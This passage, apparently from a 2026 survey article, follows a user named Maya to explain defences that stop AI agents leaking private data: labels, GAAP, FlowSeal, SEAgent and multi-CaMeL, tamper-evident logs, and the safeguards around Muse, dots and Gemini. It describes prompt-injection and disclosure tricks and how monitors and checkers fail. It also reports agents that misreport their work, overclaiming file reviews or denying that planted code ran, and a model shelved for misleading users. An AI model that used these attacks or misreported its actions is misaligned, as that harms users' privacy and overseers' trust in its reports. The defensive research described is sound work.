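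A blocked action can go to the user for approval, which brings back consent fatigue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the labels and policies so it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user vouches for it once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. It doesn't let the user declassify a whole document in the same way, because Kolluri and colleagues think that whether to share something private depends too much on the situation, so Maya would still approve messages containing private data one at a time.

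### When a label gets lost between two agents

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

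The first two agents kept to their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The text lost its "untrusted" tag as it passed between the two agents, so the notification agent's planner trusted the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads the instructions but sees only names for the data. The data keeps its tags when it is sent. In their larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. They ran the agents without policies on where data may go, and such a policy might have stopped the email to the outside address. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest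 models.

Maya's split needs the same precaution. If the history agent quotes a calendar invitation in its message to the task agent, the quotation should arrive labeled as untrusted data.

### GAAP, which trusts neither the prompt nor the model

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request and the model that does the planning. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that trusts neither. GAAP assumes that an attacker, who could be the model's provider, can read everything the model receives and choose everything it writes.

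The model therefore works without the user's data. GAAP keeps two stores that the model can't open. The private data store holds values under names such as "date of birth", and the model sees only the names. The permission store records which outside party may receive which item. Maya's booking would go like this:

1. Maya refers to her data by name, as in "Book dinner with my colleague on one of my free evenings".
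2. The model writes a Python program that fetches "free evenings" from the private data store. If the store has no such item, GAAP asks Maya to fill it in.
3. GAAP analyses the program to find out which private items could reach each outside call.
4. GAAP runs the program and stops it before each outside call to look up the item and the recipient in the permission store.
5. If it finds no entry, it asks Maya whether the colleague may have her free evenings. It saves her answer for next time, unless she allows the disclosure just once, and she can withdraw a permission later.

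The provider counts as an outside party too. If the model needs to read the restaurant's reply before deciding what to do next, GAAP first checks that Maya allows the provider to have whatever private data the reply may contain. This makes GAAP more flexible than CaMeL, which has to finish its program before it sees any results. A hidden instruction in the reply could then take over the model and ruin the booking, but the next program still couldn't send an item to anyone Maya hadn't approved. (GAAP also logs past disclosures, so that it can label private data that a service sends back.)

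GAAP needs a description of each tool to make its permission requests specific. For example, a description lets it request permission to share a single file with a single address, rather than all the user's files with everyone the email server can reach. Stanley and colleagues wrote descriptions for ten tool servers and hope that an open-source community will write and check the rest.

They tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks and three attacks. One attack told the agent to add the user's Social Security number to every tool call, one to add a phone number to emails, and one to send the Social Security number wherever the phone number belonged. GAAP blocked all three every time. The table compares it with a model that judges each tool call, with Conseca, in which a model that sees only trusted context writes the policies, and with CaMeL:

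| System | Social Security number added to calls | The 20 tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Judge model | 15% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Conseca | 0% | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| GAAP | 0% | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, one attempt | – | – | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, up to ten attempts | – | – | 71.0% |

Neither the judge nor Conseca ever stopped the attack that replaced a phone number with a Social Security number, because the swap looks harmless. That attack was possible in only a tenth of the tests. Three attacks is a small sample, but the result of zero comes more from the design than from the sample, provided that the user refuses what she should.

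GAAP interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks, giving her many chances to make a mistake, while Conseca interrupted her five times. Saved permissions reduced GAAP's interruptions, which rose to 58 when the researchers cleared the store after every task. GAAP took 13% longer on average than the unprotected agent and cost slightly less to run.

Maya's privacy depends heavily on how she names and divides her data. The model sees the names, so an item called "chemotherapy dates" reveals the treatment before anyone opens it. A permission covers an item and everything derived from it. If she lets the colleague have "calendar", a hijacked model can send the treatment entry, so her free evenings should be a separate item. GAAP doesn't protect private information she types into the request itself.

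### One request through FlowSeal

Attackers can sometimes get an agent to disclose private data without using hidden instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tricks that make disclosure look like ordinary work. The first asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. The second gives it a list of true and false statements about someone and asks it to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. The third asks by email for a one-word reply, "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

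They tried these on an agent whose prompt set out a strict procedure for obtaining consent. The agent gave away 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items, respectively. The procedure began when the agent received a request for information, but the agent often didn't recognise these as requests.

The FlowSeal defence moves the final decision out of the conversation. Suppose Maya's colleague wants to know why she is never free on certain Thursdays and shares a planning page that has a box marked "Maya's constraints".

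1. Maya or a program has registered her sensitive records in advance, each with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it.
2. The agent lists the records. It gets their numbers, categories and owners, without the contents, and learns that record 1 is about Maya's health.
3. If the agent realises that the page calls for this record, it asks for access, stating the recipient, the purpose and the channel. FlowSeal asks Maya, who agrees or refuses.
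4. If the page fools the agent, it skips that step and starts writing about the treatment. An interceptor catches every call that writes or shares something. It lets through writes to recipients Maya trusts and blocks those to recipients she has banned. The colleague is in neither group, so the text goes to a checker.
5. The checker is a separate model call. It sees the protected records and the proposed text, but none of the conversation, and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
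6. After a block, the agent can ask for access or write something less revealing.

FlowSeal cut the leaks from the three tricks to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 44.7% for the agent with the strict procedure. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion trick extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent with an advisory privacy checker and none from one with FlowSeal. The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the shared-page trick:

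| Arrangement | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the interceptor's protection depends on the checker's judgement. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected content can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". That is a large exception when the checker is a language model. The checker's job is easier than the agent's because it has only two inputs and gives a one-word answer, and the attacker can't send it messages directly. But the text it reads may include words the agent copied from the attacker's page, and the researchers did not test prompt injection.

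The checker can also be too strict for Maya. It is instructed to block anything derived from a protected record, and that includes her free evenings, which are worked out from her treatment dates. In a test where the owner would have consented, FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, because it asked for consent less often.

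### Rules about whole paths

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, meaning the system sets the rules and no agent can grant itself an exception. Each tool has five labels: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether its output is personal. Agents and databases have simpler labels.

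As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents have passed information to which others. Before a tool runs, conventional code checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool, however many agents lie between them. Another stops an untrusted agent from getting a trusted one to use a sensitive tool on its behalf, which would help if a hijacked task agent tried to use Maya's history agent this way. SEAgent also clears the agents' context after each round and brings back only relevant earlier entries, along with their origins. This also limits label creep.

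No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on an extended version of InjecAgent. Of the AgentDojo attacks, 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent and 0.8% against IsolateGPT. In a test of ordinary tool use, SEAgent was about as accurate as the unprotected agent and raised only two false alarms. With its memory component on, however, its accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. The researchers found no large benchmark for untrusted agents, so the evidence there is a worked example.

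Path rules like the email rule can be blunt. If Maya's calendar counts as highly sensitive, SEAgent would block the message offering Tuesday just as it would block one containing her diagnosis, since both follow the same path. She could change the rule from "deny" to "ask", but then she would have to judge each message herself.

### Where the guarantee can fail

All these systems depend on correct labels. In one conversation, FlowSeal released a health detail because nobody had registered it as a protected record. For SEAgent, OpenAI's o1 proposed labels for the tools in one benchmark and people corrected them. Personal data is harder to label than tools. If a friend emails "good luck at the hospital on Thursday", the message reveals the same secret as Maya's calendar, but a program that labels by source would treat it as ordinary mail.

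The check must also cover every way data can get out. An interceptor on tool calls can't detect when a tool opens its own network connection or writes to a folder that the task agent can read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends using labels in addition to least privilege, so Maya's agents still need separate accounts and files.

Policies can be wrong even when the code enforces them perfectly. Under a rule that lets calendar data go to anyone in Maya's address book, sending her colleague the treatment entry would pass every check. *SPA* (2026) points out that rules written separately for each tool, like CaMeL's, are more expressive than a single flow rule, but the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers. *APPA* (2026) lets approved programs label data that arrives unlabeled, up to a preset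 limit, and its guarantee assumes that they never choose a label that is too permissive.

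## Logs of what the agents tell each other

When a label is wrong or a rule is too permissive, private data gets out even though every check passes. Reviewers can discover this only by reading the agents' messages afterwards, so the system needs to keep a record of them. Reviewers must be able to trust that record, and it shouldn't become another copy of Maya's history.

### What an entry should contain

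Many agents already leave some record of their work, mainly to help developers with debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* is a good guide to what such records lack. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it or whether it included private data. A reviewer of Maya's dinner would need all of these. When the history agent releases her dietary restriction, the gate might write this entry:

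| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 3 |
| User's request | R-207, "Book a dinner with my colleague" |
| Sender | History agent |
| Recipient | Task agent, which may pass the data on only to the restaurant |
| Purpose | To let the kitchen prepare her meal |
| Data released | D-88, a reference to the words "no raw food" in a separate encrypted store |
| Rule relied on | Maya's rule 2, version 1: restaurants may know what she can't eat, but not why |
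| Decision | Allowed |
| Time | Monday the 11th, 14:02:15 |

When the task agent submits the booking, the program that sends the form adds another log entry with the same request number and lists the restaurant as the recipient. Maya can then trace the fact from her history to the restaurant.

The log should also record refusals. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine and adds a row to its log for every decision. If a restaurant's page made the task agent ask for Maya's appointments six times, the log would show six refusals and reveal the attack, even though nothing leaked.

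The rule or approval has to match what the agent sent. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before one email went to a press address. The firm's authorisation server, which issues the real permissions, has none for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the firm's policy. An agent's note that "Maya said yes" is equally weak evidence. The log entry should cite an approval, recorded by the permission program, that names the restaurant and the dietary restriction.

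### Why the gate has to write the log

If Maya asks her assistant whether it read her treatment records, its answer may be wrong. The harness may have trimmed the relevant part from the model's context window, or the model may have a hidden instruction to deny reading them.

Even without an attacker, agents often misreport what they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then checked the tool records. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of the reports on those runs, 80.4% were misleading because they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

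Those agents claimed to have read more than they had, whereas Maya would worry about an agent that claims to have read less than it has. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports some false denials. The researchers planted code that would run in place of a legitimate software module. The code ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the problem, and some of those denied that the code had run, though independent logs showed that it had.

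Honest reports also leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with their tool calls in 5,851 real programming sessions. A closing message referred to about one action in eleven. That may be enough for a programmer who wants to know whether the bug is fixed, but the message could leave out the one action that opened Maya's medical file.

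The harness's own log is better, but it isn't independent either. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, dropped tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the harness refused them and saved neither the calls nor its refusal, leaving a record that looked complete.

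The gate is a natural place for the log because the task agent should have no other route to the history agent. A program at the gate can log each message before delivering it, and hold the message back if logging fails. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes similar recorders at model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. The recorders are not agents, so they can't follow instructions in the text they record. If Maya's gate uses a language model to judge messages, ordinary code should still write the log.

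### GAAP's disclosure log

GAAP, the system that keeps private values away from the model, also keeps a log of what it has disclosed. Each row holds the private item, the outside party that received it, the time, and the names and values of the arguments in the tool call. Stanley and colleagues use this log for later decisions as well as for review. For Maya, it could work like this:

1. GAAP sends "no raw food" to the restaurant and records that the restaurant now has her dietary restriction.
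2. A month later, Maya asks her assistant to fetch the old booking confirmation and email it to her colleague.
3. GAAP looks up the restaurant in the log. Since the confirmation might repeat her dietary restriction, GAAP labels it accordingly.
4. Before sending the email, GAAP checks whether the colleague may have that item. It finds no permission and asks Maya.

Without the log, GAAP would still ask her about sharing the restaurant's reply, but she would have to remember what the reply might contain. The same lookup lets GAAP reattach a private value's label when the agent writes the value to a file early in a long task and reads the file much later. A description of the restaurant's booking tool can prevent needless questions by stating which details its replies never repeat.

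If Maya allows a disclosure "just once", GAAP doesn't save the permission, but it still logs the disclosure because the restaurant keeps the information after the permission ends.

GAAP can log only what passes through it. If Maya phones the restaurant and mentions her treatment, the log will have no row for the call. Stanley and colleagues also warn that the log can grow without limit. As described, the rows don't include the purpose, the user's request or the permission relied on, all of which would be useful to a reviewer. GAAP stores its data in an ordinary SQLite database, and a person who can write to such a database can normally change a row without leaving a trace.

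### Detecting changes with hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses digests, short checksums that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from data. Any change to the data gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

In a hash chain, each digest covers the new entry and the previous digest:

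*dᵢ* = *H*(*dᵢ*₋₁ ∥ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, ∥ means joining two pieces of data, and *d*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose Maya's log has five entries and her phone has saved the final digest, *d*₅. Someone then edits entry 3 to say "no shellfish":

1. Entry 3 is an input to *d*₃, so *d*₃ changes.
2. *d*₃ is an input to *d*₄, so *d*₄ changes too.
3. *d*₄ is an input to *d*₅, which no longer matches the copy on Maya's phone.

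The copy on the phone is essential because someone who controls the whole log can edit entry 3, recompute the last three digests and produce a chain that looks valid. They can also delete entries 4 and 5, because the first three entries alone form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening that uses such a log, therefore recommends keeping both the latest digest and the number of entries somewhere else. That place needs a different owner. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that users still have to trust the operator if the operator also runs the supposedly independent log.

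Long hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain ending in a known digest, an auditor must process every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. With eight entries, the logger computes a digest for each, *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes *h*₁ with *h*₂, *h*₃ with *h*₄ and so on to get four digests, and repeats the pairing to get two, then one, called the root.

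To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the logger supplies the entry and three digests: *h*₄, the combined digest of entries 1 and 2, and the combined digest of entries 5 to 8. The auditor computes *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with each supplied digest in turn, and compares the result with the known root. Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 digests. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes plus the entry.

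Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built such a log for 80 million events. Their proofs took about 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB. Their tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, so a logger can't change earlier entries between two audits without being detected. But someone has to request these proofs and compare the roots that different people have received, or a dishonest logger could show Maya one history and an auditor another.

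The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained digests back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Certificate Transparency, which logs websites' security certificates, uses Merkle trees at internet scale.

### What an unaltered log can leave out

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the digest was recorded, but not that the entries were true or that the log is complete. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by giving the coding harness aider a hash chain and making it write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

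Zhao states the problem of omissions as a short proof. Suppose the agent's log contains two approved emails. Those may be the only emails it sent, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log, its signatures and its digests are identical in both cases, so no honest method that reads only this log can confirm that a person approved every email.

If Maya's company claims that she approved every disclosure, confirming the claim requires evidence about every route the data could take. Refuting it requires much less evidence. One email that the agent demonstrably sent is enough if a complete list of the permissions she gave doesn't include it.

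That evidence has to come from a log written by something other than the harness. Dai and colleagues put one logging program between the harness and the model, and another on the machine to record which processes ran and which files changed. They then compared these logs with the harness's own record, treating anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or alteration. The comparison caught all 28 false aider records. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

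For Maya, the second record could be the mail server's list of sent messages. If it shows four emails from the task agent and the gate's log shows three, one email bypassed the gate. Numbering the messages on each channel also makes a missing one easy to spot, but only if someone is watching that channel. Neither list would show messages that the agents passed through a shared file.

Two separately written logs can also agree on something false. In another of Dai and colleagues' tests, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it, so the record and the logged model traffic matched. Only the process log showed the failure. Likewise, if a hijacked history agent encodes Maya's treatment dates as a choice of dinner slots, the gate will log the slots accurately, but the log won't show that they encode the dates.

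### Keeping the log from becoming a second history

The most complete log is also the most dangerous to keep, because a copy of everything the history agent sends to its model would contain every clinic letter the agent has read. Even GAAP's smaller log contains argument values. A thief, a curious employee or someone with a court order could use the log to get the information the compartments were meant to protect.

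Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to decide the question, with limits on access and retention. Maya's entry follows this advice by storing the reference D-88 instead of the words. The gate can encrypt the words under a separate key, and deleting them later shouldn't break the chain. In aiAuthZ, each row's digest covers a digest of the content rather than the encrypted content, so the rest of the chain can still be verified after the encrypted content is deleted. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction.

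The digest of the content remains, however, and can reveal the content. Although SHA-256 can't be reversed, anyone can compute the digest of a guess and compare the two. Someone who sees the digest of "no raw food" can compute the digests of a thousand common dietary restrictions and look for a match, which takes an ordinary laptop less than a second. A treatment date is even easier to guess, because a year has only 365 possible dates.

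A salted commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number, the salt *r*, before computing the digest of the message *m*:

*c* = *H*(*r* ∥ *m*)

The log keeps *c*, and the encrypted store keeps *r* and *m*. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each guess at the message. If Maya wants to prove what the restaurant received, she gives an auditor *r* and *m*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. The company can't claim later that the entry said "no shellfish", because it would need another salt and message with the same digest. Once the store deletes both values, *c* is useless for guessing the message. Each entry needs a new salt, or two restaurants that received the same restriction would have matching digests.

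This works well with a Merkle tree. Maya can show an auditor the restaurant entry and the 20 or so digests that prove it belongs to the log, without showing the entries about her clinic.

Salts don't hide the other fields. A message to an oncology clinic every three weeks reveals a good deal even without its content, so different readers need different views of the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes deriving each view from one common record and keeping the same identifier in all of them. Maya could see everything, a security engineer could see decisions and error codes without names, and an auditor could see the disputed entries, but the task agent should see nothing.

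Deletion is harder for a log that the system still uses. If GAAP deleted its record that the restaurant had received Maya's dietary restriction, it could no longer warn her that an old confirmation might contain it. It could, though, delete the argument values after a few weeks and keep only the name of the item and the recipient. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the logger delete selected old events and prove that it deleted only what the agreed rule allowed.

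### Who reads the log

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 57.9% of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. But people who want logs may not read them, and those who do miss a lot.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, but the cart contained only two. A clearer display designed by the researchers helped people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy. Those who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right.

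Altered logs are difficult to spot too. Dai and colleagues had three people read each record and took the majority view. The readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% and 42%. Mechanical comparison with a second record did far better than the readers or either model.

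The readers in these studies were given long accounts of an agent's work. A gate's log of one dinner might have six short entries, which should be easier to check, but none of the studies tested whether users notice an improper disclosure in such a log. Health records are a closer comparison, since some patients can see who has opened theirs. In *Usability of the Swedish Accessible Electronic Health Record*, some patients in Uppsala used the log to follow their own care, for example to check on a referral. They wanted it to show where each reader worked, because they learned little from a name alone.

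An unexplained name in a log can also cause alarm. In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, a survey in four countries, between 8% and 16% of patients reported that someone had accessed their record against their will. The researchers suspect that some had only seen an unfamiliar name in the log, and note that patients can't easily judge whether access was proper. In *The Record is Our Work Tool!*, one Swedish doctor asked whether the patient was "supposed to act as the police".

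Estonia's Information System Authority runs a Data Tracker that shows citizens how public bodies have used their data. According to *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a University of Tartu page, the tracker doesn't show which fields someone queried, which employee or system did so, or why. Maya couldn't learn from a log line such as "agent 7 read profile" which details the agent read or why, but she could judge an entry such as "Told the restaurant that you don't eat raw food, for Tuesday's booking".

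Maya shouldn't have to read every line of the log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the work of oversight can outgrow people's capacity to intervene, and that agents' messages can drift into forms people can't understand. If the messages are typed, an ordinary program can check that every entry cites a rule that was in force and a recipient the rule covers, then show Maya only the exceptions. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that checks an agent's data handling against privacy policies while the agent runs, and lets users add their own rules. Such a program will approve a disclosure that follows a bad rule, so Maya should occasionally see a sample of the approved entries too.

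A language model could check the log for disclosures that are allowed but unusual. The log can hold both private data and text from a restaurant's page, so this model should be able to send only a fixed set of warnings.

The company can compare many users' logs and notice that one restaurant's page keeps triggering requests for medical records, a pattern Maya couldn't see in her log alone. But she may also want to check the company itself. An outside auditor is more independent, but needs a question precise enough to answer. Zhao's method requires the auditor and the company to agree, before anyone opens the log, on the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Your assistant protects your privacy" is too vague to audit this way, but "In December, the task agent sent no health information to anyone except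 the clinic" can be checked if the mail server and the booking program supply their own records. If a week of those records is missing and the rest show no violation, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing week.

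## How Muse, dots and Gemini divide access

By the end of 2026, Maya can give her dinner booking to an agent from any of three large companies. Meta launched Muse on September 8, OpenAI announced its agents, called dots, on September 29, and Google described the defences around Gemini's agent features in November. All three do much of their work on isolated cloud machines and have a separate component that checks what the agent is about to do. But in each, the same agent reads Maya's calendar and writes to her colleague, so none of them separates a history agent from a task agent.

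### Muse's runtime cell and the services around it

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with its own browser and storage. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the machine as "two isolated security domains on one box". One domain, the runtime cell, is a Linux container that holds the harness, the user's workspace and files, and the tools Muse runs for her. The cell has its own file system and network interface, and Linux blocks certain system calls from inside it. A program with full administrator rights in the cell has no special rights on the machine around it.

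Meta keeps the security services outside the cell, because the cell has to handle untrusted text such as web pages and incoming mail:

- A safety service uses its own models and classifiers to inspect what goes to the main language model and what comes back. One of its jobs is to spot prompt injection.
- A credential service holds the real passwords and access tokens. Muse works with stand-ins, and the real values replace them only at the network boundary, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*.
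- The Sentinel, which Meta calls an agent in its own right, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can't override it.

The stand-ins work like the placeholders in Willison's pattern, so a restaurant's page can't get Maya's mail password out of Muse. Stripe's Link service does something similar for payments by creating a one-time card number for each purchase.

Muse asks the user for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and the Sentinel can ask too. The Sentinel's question reaches Maya without passing through the main model, so a hijacked Muse can't suppress it or answer it for her. She can also open an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. The trail would show that Muse emailed her colleague, but it might not show which of her records Muse had read first.

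### What Muse can read

Muse can read nearly everything Maya gives it. That includes the files in its workspace, what it remembers about her, and whatever her connected services return, which may be mail, calendar entries, health data, Instagram posts or readings from her car. She chooses what Muse can do with each service, so she can let it read her mail but not send any. The Muse apps on her phone and laptop may give it more data. Muse can't access her passwords, her card numbers, the file system outside the cell or other users' machines.

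Muse's design mainly hides credentials and controls what leaves the machine, but it does not hide the history from the acting agent. Meta advertises combining memory with action, giving the example of a Muse that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations.

Muse has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so the rule requires a check, which the Sentinel and the approval prompts provide. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against a single user.

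The Sentinel's job is hardest when private data travels along a legitimate route. Suppose a restaurant's page gets Muse to copy Maya's treatment dates into the "special requests" box of a real booking form. Maya chose this destination and asked for a booking, so the Sentinel would have to recognise that the dates don't belong in that box. In a divided assistant, the task agent couldn't copy the dates because it wouldn't have them.

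### What a dot can do while nobody is asking

A dot also has its own cloud computer and browser. Maya can open that computer at any time to see what the dot is doing, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. She can connect her mail, calendar and files, and add health and financial information through plugins. The dot can then book her table through OpenTable, which OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, lists as a partner service.

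Maya's Custom Rules determine which actions her dot may take alone, which need her approval and which it may never take. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* explains that if an action could affect her accounts or share information, a separate check called auto-review then compares it with her instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements before the dot acts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes the check as separate from the dot.

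There is good reason not to leave this to the dot's own judgement. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that, the day before the launch, OpenAI shelved a more powerful version of the Astra model behind dots because it was too willing to mislead users about its actions.

Like Muse, a dot can use some secrets without seeing them. It can sign in with a saved password that the model never receives, and ChatGPT Wallet hides the card number from both the dot and the shop. Wallet purchases need the user's approval and a biometric check. But a dot can make approved purchases with a card the user has already saved on a shop's website, as Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out.

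Proactive research, as OpenAI calls it, is the part of the design closest to real separation. A dot can look through connected apps for useful news before the user requests anything. During this research, its tools can read and save private notes, but they can't directly send messages, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Neither Custom Rules nor the dot can loosen these limits, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. In Rule of Two terms, this background mode has untrusted input and private data but no direct way to send anything out. If a malicious invitation reaches Maya's calendar overnight, the dot may read it but can't email her appointments to anyone during that research.

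The notes are the weak point, because if the dot copies the invitation's hidden instruction into them, it may read the instruction the next day, when it is working on a task and has its sending tools back. Auto-review would then have to catch whatever the dot did as a result. OpenAI has restricted what the agent can do at certain times, whereas a compartment would always restrict what the sending agent can read.

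### Permissions and memories that spread

Plugin permissions apply across dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. If Maya once connected her mail to ChatGPT just to find an old receipt, her dot, a much more active program, can use that connection too.

When Maya disconnects an app, her dot can't fetch anything new from it but keeps what it has already saved. If the dot has saved that she is at a clinic every third Thursday, it keeps that memory after she disconnects her calendar. In September, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories, and could erase them only by resetting the whole dot. In December, they still couldn't delete individual memories. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users must delete a dot to clear what it has retained, and that doing so doesn't remove any chats, files and memories that ChatGPT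 has saved separately.

She can tell the dot not to use the information, but Tom's Guide warns that a privacy instruction doesn't restrict access. OpenClaw's rule about its memory file has the same weakness.

Texting a dot is convenient, but it also involves an outside company. Since October, some US users have been able to text their dot, which has the same memory and plugins in those conversations. OpenAI sends and receives the texts through Linq, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). If Maya discusses her free evenings by text, Linq handles those messages too.

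The December update made dots less likely to ask again for a permission the user has already given, which should reduce consent fatigue. But it also makes the scope of each permission more important, because the user has fewer chances to notice a mistake. OpenAI added a Privacy Center and a view of current tasks, background monitoring and recent results.

### Gemini's layers

Google's approach is to put several imperfect checks in a row. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* illustrates them with a user who asks why last month's electric bill was $389:

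1. Gemini opens a browser on a microVM, a small virtual machine with hardware isolation. At the electricity company's sign-in page, it hands the live browser to the user. Google's password manager can fill in the login without showing the password to the model.
2. Classifiers scan her old bills, emails and web pages for hidden instructions before the planner, the model that chooses the steps, receives them. The model has its own checks as well.
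3. Gemini writes scripts to compare hourly use with peak prices. A component called Policy Guardian inspects each command, script and file edit before it runs. Fixed rules let routine commands through quickly, and a language model judges the doubtful ones against her original request and the session so far.
4. Gemini finds that the heat pump starts at about 4 p.m., during the most expensive hours.
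5. If it then tries to do something on a website or in a connected app, the Action Safety Agent compares her request, the steps taken so far and the exact action. It asks for her confirmation if the action would have a real-world impact.

Throughout, rules outside the model limit which links Gemini can open and which outside addresses it can send data to, and they apply even if no one detects the injection. Without such limits, an attacker can have an agent open a web address that contains the stolen text, which sends the data out while the agent seems only to be reading a page.

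Unlike the guard that Wen and colleagues tested, Policy Guardian can also return feedback, so that the planner tries a safer approach.

The planner still reads the user's mail and decides what to do on websites. In Maya's case, the Action Safety Agent would check that she wanted an email to her colleague. An email that offered Tuesday and mentioned the clinic would match that request. The agent's three inputs don't include a list of what the colleague may know. Maya might notice the mention of the clinic if Gemini asks her to confirm. Google says its testers planted injections in documents, emails and web pages to try to make Gemini leak data or skip confirmations, but it gives no success rates.

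### The three designs side by side

| Component | Can read | Can send | Stores or logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse's main agent | Workspace, memories, connected services, some data from the user's devices | Anything the Sentinel approves | Memories; an audit trail shows its actions and plans |
| Muse's credential service | Real passwords and tokens | Credentials, at the network boundary | The credentials |
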